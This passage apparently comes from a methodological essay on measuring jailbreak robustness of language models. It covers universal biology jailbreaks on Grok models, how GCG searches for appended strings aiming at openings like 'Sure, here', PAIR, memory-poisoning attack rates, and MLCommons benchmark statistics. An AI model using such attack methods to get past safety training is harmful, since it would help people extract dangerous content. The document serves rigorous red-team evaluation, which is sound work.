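Timm and colleagues write that Grok 4.5 "eliminates" the ten universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found on Grok 4.3. Zero successes in 500 rule out a true rate above about 0.6%, if the jailbreaks are independent. But a jailbreak counts as universal only if it succeeds on about 75% of requests, so a small improvement could remove all ten. If each had succeeded on 77% of requests against Grok 4.3 and 73% against Grok 4.5, the count would drop from ten to zero even though Grok 4.5 would be barely safer. Publishing each jailbreak's success rate would let readers distinguish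 such a small improvement from a real fix. Biology was one of five domains, and in the other four, Grok 4.5's counts were comparable to Grok 4.3's or higher.

### Significant gaps with other causes

A very small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a gap, but it does not show that robustness caused the gap. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to append to a request, against Llama 2 7B on 100 behaviors. The model normally starts its responses with an invisible whitespace token. The attack succeeded at some point in its search on 91% of behaviors when its code accounted for this token, and on 63% when it did not.

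This 28-point gap has a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and remains significant with a design effect of 2, even though both runs used the same model. If an evaluator made this mistake with one of two equally robust models, that model would appear far more robust, and testing more behaviors would only make the false result look more certain.

Training can also make a model resist one method of attack without making it generally safer. Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the response begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues found that several models with extra safety training were extremely unlikely to use that phrase, even in response to a harmless request. This is probably because their training data contained similar phrases. Such models may resist attacks that aim for this opening while remaining vulnerable to others. For instance, R2D2, a model trained against GCG,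 holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same opening, but it remains susceptible to PAIR, which relies less on it.

A claim of greater robustness based on one attack should name that attack. A comparison across several unrelated attacks is better evidence of general robustness, but only if the evaluator checks that each attack works properly on every model.

### What current benchmark reports do about uncertainty

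Timm and colleagues report 95% Wilson intervals with their headline counts. For the random search, the intervals are 50 to 80 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 for Grok 4.5 and 11 to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they do not overlap. However, they do not account for clustering among related jailbreaks.

Pan and colleagues give confidence intervals in an appendix but not in their main table of rates. They count an attack only on eligible queries, which are those the agent answers correctly both with no memory and with an unaltered memory. The eligible queries therefore differ from model to model, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the rates as a direct safety ranking. For the same reason, the set size of 1,342 in the table above is only an upper limit on the number of queries behind each rate.

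When an attack success rate counts only the queries a model handles correctly without an attack, a model that fails the harder queries is scored only on the easier ones. Two models' rates can then have different estimands, which confidence intervals cannot fix. An evaluator could instead compare the models on the queries that both handle correctly without an attack, which would also allow a paired test. Both rates would then describe the same set of queries, though a narrower one.

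Pan and colleagues also checked the automated evaluator of the written answers. Two other language models reviewed 120 cases, divided equally among the models and attacks, and agreed with the evaluator on 93% to 95% of judgments. They note that this measures consistency, not accuracy, because the language models may share errors. With 20 cases per model, the check could not have revealed a modest difference between models in the evaluator's error rate.

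The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry consortium, goes furthest in withholding results it cannot support. The benchmark tests eight open-weight systems on 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, first unchanged and then rewritten by attacks. It publishes an overall result for each system and combined results for each hazard, but not each system's result on each hazard. MLCommons decided to publish those only with margins of error, and concluded that it could not yet calculate adequate ones. Any margin would have reflected only sampling error, not the judge's errors.

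The small number of requests alone would justify this caution. If a system gave no unsafe responses to the 24 unchanged requests for one hazard, its true rate could still be as high as 12%. Two systems could easily differ by 10 points on a hazard by chance.

MLCommons is less strict with its overall results. Its main measure is the "resilience gap", the increase in a system's rate of unsafe responses under attack, which the text gives without intervals. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B has a gap of 3.3 points. The hazard totals imply that each system responded once to each unchanged request, so each baseline rate is based on 264 responses. If GPT-OSS's baseline rate were near the average of 11%, that rate alone would have a margin of error of plus or minus 3.8 points. The attacked requests are versions of the same 264 requests, which may reduce the uncertainty of the gap, but the published rates don't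 show by how much.

Three systems were safer under attack than without one. MLCommons suggests several explanations, such as the systems failing to understand the rewritten requests or a judge failing to decode the responses. Chance could also explain the result, especially where the change is small.

The main comparison is between three smaller systems, whose gaps average about 21 points, and five larger ones, whose gaps average about zero, as the overall average of 7.6 points implies. MLCommons calls the difference preliminary. Even if all three smaller systems had wider gaps than all five larger ones, an exact test that treats the eight systems as the sample would give a p-value of 0.036, the lowest possible with so few systems. One of the smaller systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used in generating one of the attacks and choosing the attack settings, which MLCommons acknowledges may exaggerate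 its gap.

The benchmark converts rates into grades, which hide small differences. A system gets "Good" if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system. If both had a true rate of 10% on 264 independent requests, the system would fall outside that band by chance about 7% of the time. Grades are a sensible way to discourage readers from comparing decimals, but systems close to a boundary can still receive different grades by chance. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a rate of at most 0.1%. A system with no unsafe responses to the 264 unchanged requests would earn this grade for its baseline, even though its true rate could be as high as 1.1%.

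### Judge error rates that do not fit the results

MLCommons published its judge's error rates, which are high. On 859 human-labeled responses, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

These rates cannot hold for the benchmark's own results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if none were unsafe. In the benchmark, it flagged 11.1% of responses to unchanged requests and 18.7% of responses to attacked ones. The most successful category of attack reached 35.7%. Applying the usual correction to the attacked responses gives an impossible true rate of −42%.

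The human-labeled responses were probably harder to judge than the typical benchmark response. They came from only 15 original requests, and all involved attacks, whereas the benchmark may contain many plain refusals that the judge recognizes easily. Nobody can use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results. MLCommons notes that the errors may vary between systems and attacks and may not cancel in comparisons.

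### The case for small sets

Beyer and colleagues criticize small test sets but also present the case for them, which is that strong attacks require a lot of computation. With default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes per behavior, where one forward pass is the computation a model performs to produce one token. That is about 26 million passes per model for 100 behaviors and over 100 million for 400. PAIR needs fewer, about 60,000 per behavior, plus the computation for judging. Requiring tests on 1,000 behaviors would exclude many university groups from this research.

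Small test sets are enough to detect large effects. Beyer and colleagues cite a study that tailored attacks to individual models and reached very high success rates on only 50 requests. When two models have success rates near 50% and each is tested on 50 behaviors, an observed gap is statistically significant if it is at least about 20 points, or about 28 points with a design effect of 2. With 400 behaviors, the thresholds are about 7 and 10 points. A researcher who wants to show that an attack raises a model's rate from 10% to 90% needs no more than 50 behaviors, and extra computing power would be better used to try the attack on other models.

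Beyer and colleagues mention two further arguments. The first is that 100 carefully selected questions can closely approximate a model's score on all of MMLU. This could make tests cheaper, but it reproduces the score on a fixed list of questions, and the approximation adds its own error. It is unclear whether it would work for attacks, because the hardest behaviors can differ from one attack to another. The second argument is that machine learning has made rapid progress despite flawed metrics, for example in image generation. That is a reason to expect better methods eventually, but it is little help to a developer who has to choose between two models now, because a particular comparison can be wrong even if the field is improving.

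Compute limits also don't justify small test sets when each request needs only one response. A 500-token response takes about 500 forward passes, so one GCG search uses about as much compute as 500 responses. Tests of needless refusals don't require an attack. At the rates Beyer and colleagues estimated for o1 and Claude on XSTest, the difference between the models would have been statistically significant with about 400 harmless requests. The public set CoCoNot has 1,306 such requests, and the same rates on that set would have given a p-value of 0.0004.

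Small sets also create extra work for other researchers. If each group picks its own 50 behaviors, anyone comparing a new model with earlier ones has to rerun every evaluation on the new selection. Beyer and colleagues propose that each benchmark include a small, fixed subset for development and a full set for main claims. They acknowledge that researchers may come to accept results on the small subset as sufficient. Reviewers would have to insist on the full set whenever a paper claims a difference too small for the subset to detect.

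A reasonable compromise is to choose the number of test behaviors based on the size of the effect claimed. Fifty behaviors can be enough to show that an attack breaks most models, but showing that one model is 5 points more robust than another usually takes several hundred, even with a paired test.

### What a report must publish for others to check it

Most of the uncertainty in the comparisons above arose because the evaluators did not report information they had. The table lists what readers need to check a claim that one model is more robust than another.

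| Information to publish | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| The behaviors used and the rule for choosing them | Which requests the claim covers, and whether another model can take the same test |
| The verdict for each behavior, attempt and model, with codes for category, template and attack run | Paired tests, clustering, response noise and the rate within any number of attempts |
| Chat template, system prompt, decoding settings, response length and attack code | Whether both models faced the same attack, and whether it worked properly on each |
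| The attempt limit and stopping rule, with any failed or excluded runs | Whether the two rates estimate the same quantity |
| Human labels for a random sample of each model's responses | Whether the judge's errors could explain the gap |
| All models and attacks tested, and which comparison the evaluators planned in advance | How much correction the p-value needs for multiple comparisons |

A paper without space for all this can report the essentials in a few lines, as in this hypothetical example: "On 200 behaviors in 20 categories, the attack succeeded against both models on 26, only against A on 4, only against B on 18 and against neither on 152. The gap is 7 points, with a standard error of 2.9 points clustered by category. In random samples of 100 responses per model, humans overturned 3 verdicts for A (2 false positives) and 4 for B (3 false positives)." Readers can use these figures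 to calculate the exact paired p-value, see the effect of clustering and judge whether the human corrections are large enough to matter.

Such reporting takes little effort, but researchers have little incentive to do it. Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks whose code runs without changes receive more citations, while measures of code quality such as maintainability made no detectable difference. Users may therefore value convenience more than careful work. Beyer and colleagues want conferences to make reporting rules for this field mandatory and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them.

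The most serious objection to full publication is misuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps its attack prompts secret because attackers could use them and developers could train models on them. It also withholds results that would reveal which system is weakest on a given hazard. Releasing the verdicts with codes in place of hazard names would not fully protect that information. The published totals for each hazard are mostly distinct, so readers could add up the verdicts and match many of the codes to hazards.

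Evaluators can give auditors secure access, as MLCommons already does, or publish the comparisons instead of the underlying data. For each pair of systems, they can report the gap and its standard error, calculated on the shared requests with all versions of a request treated as one cluster. For eight systems, this would be a table of 28 gaps with their standard errors, which would not reveal the prompts or the hazard on which any system is weakest.
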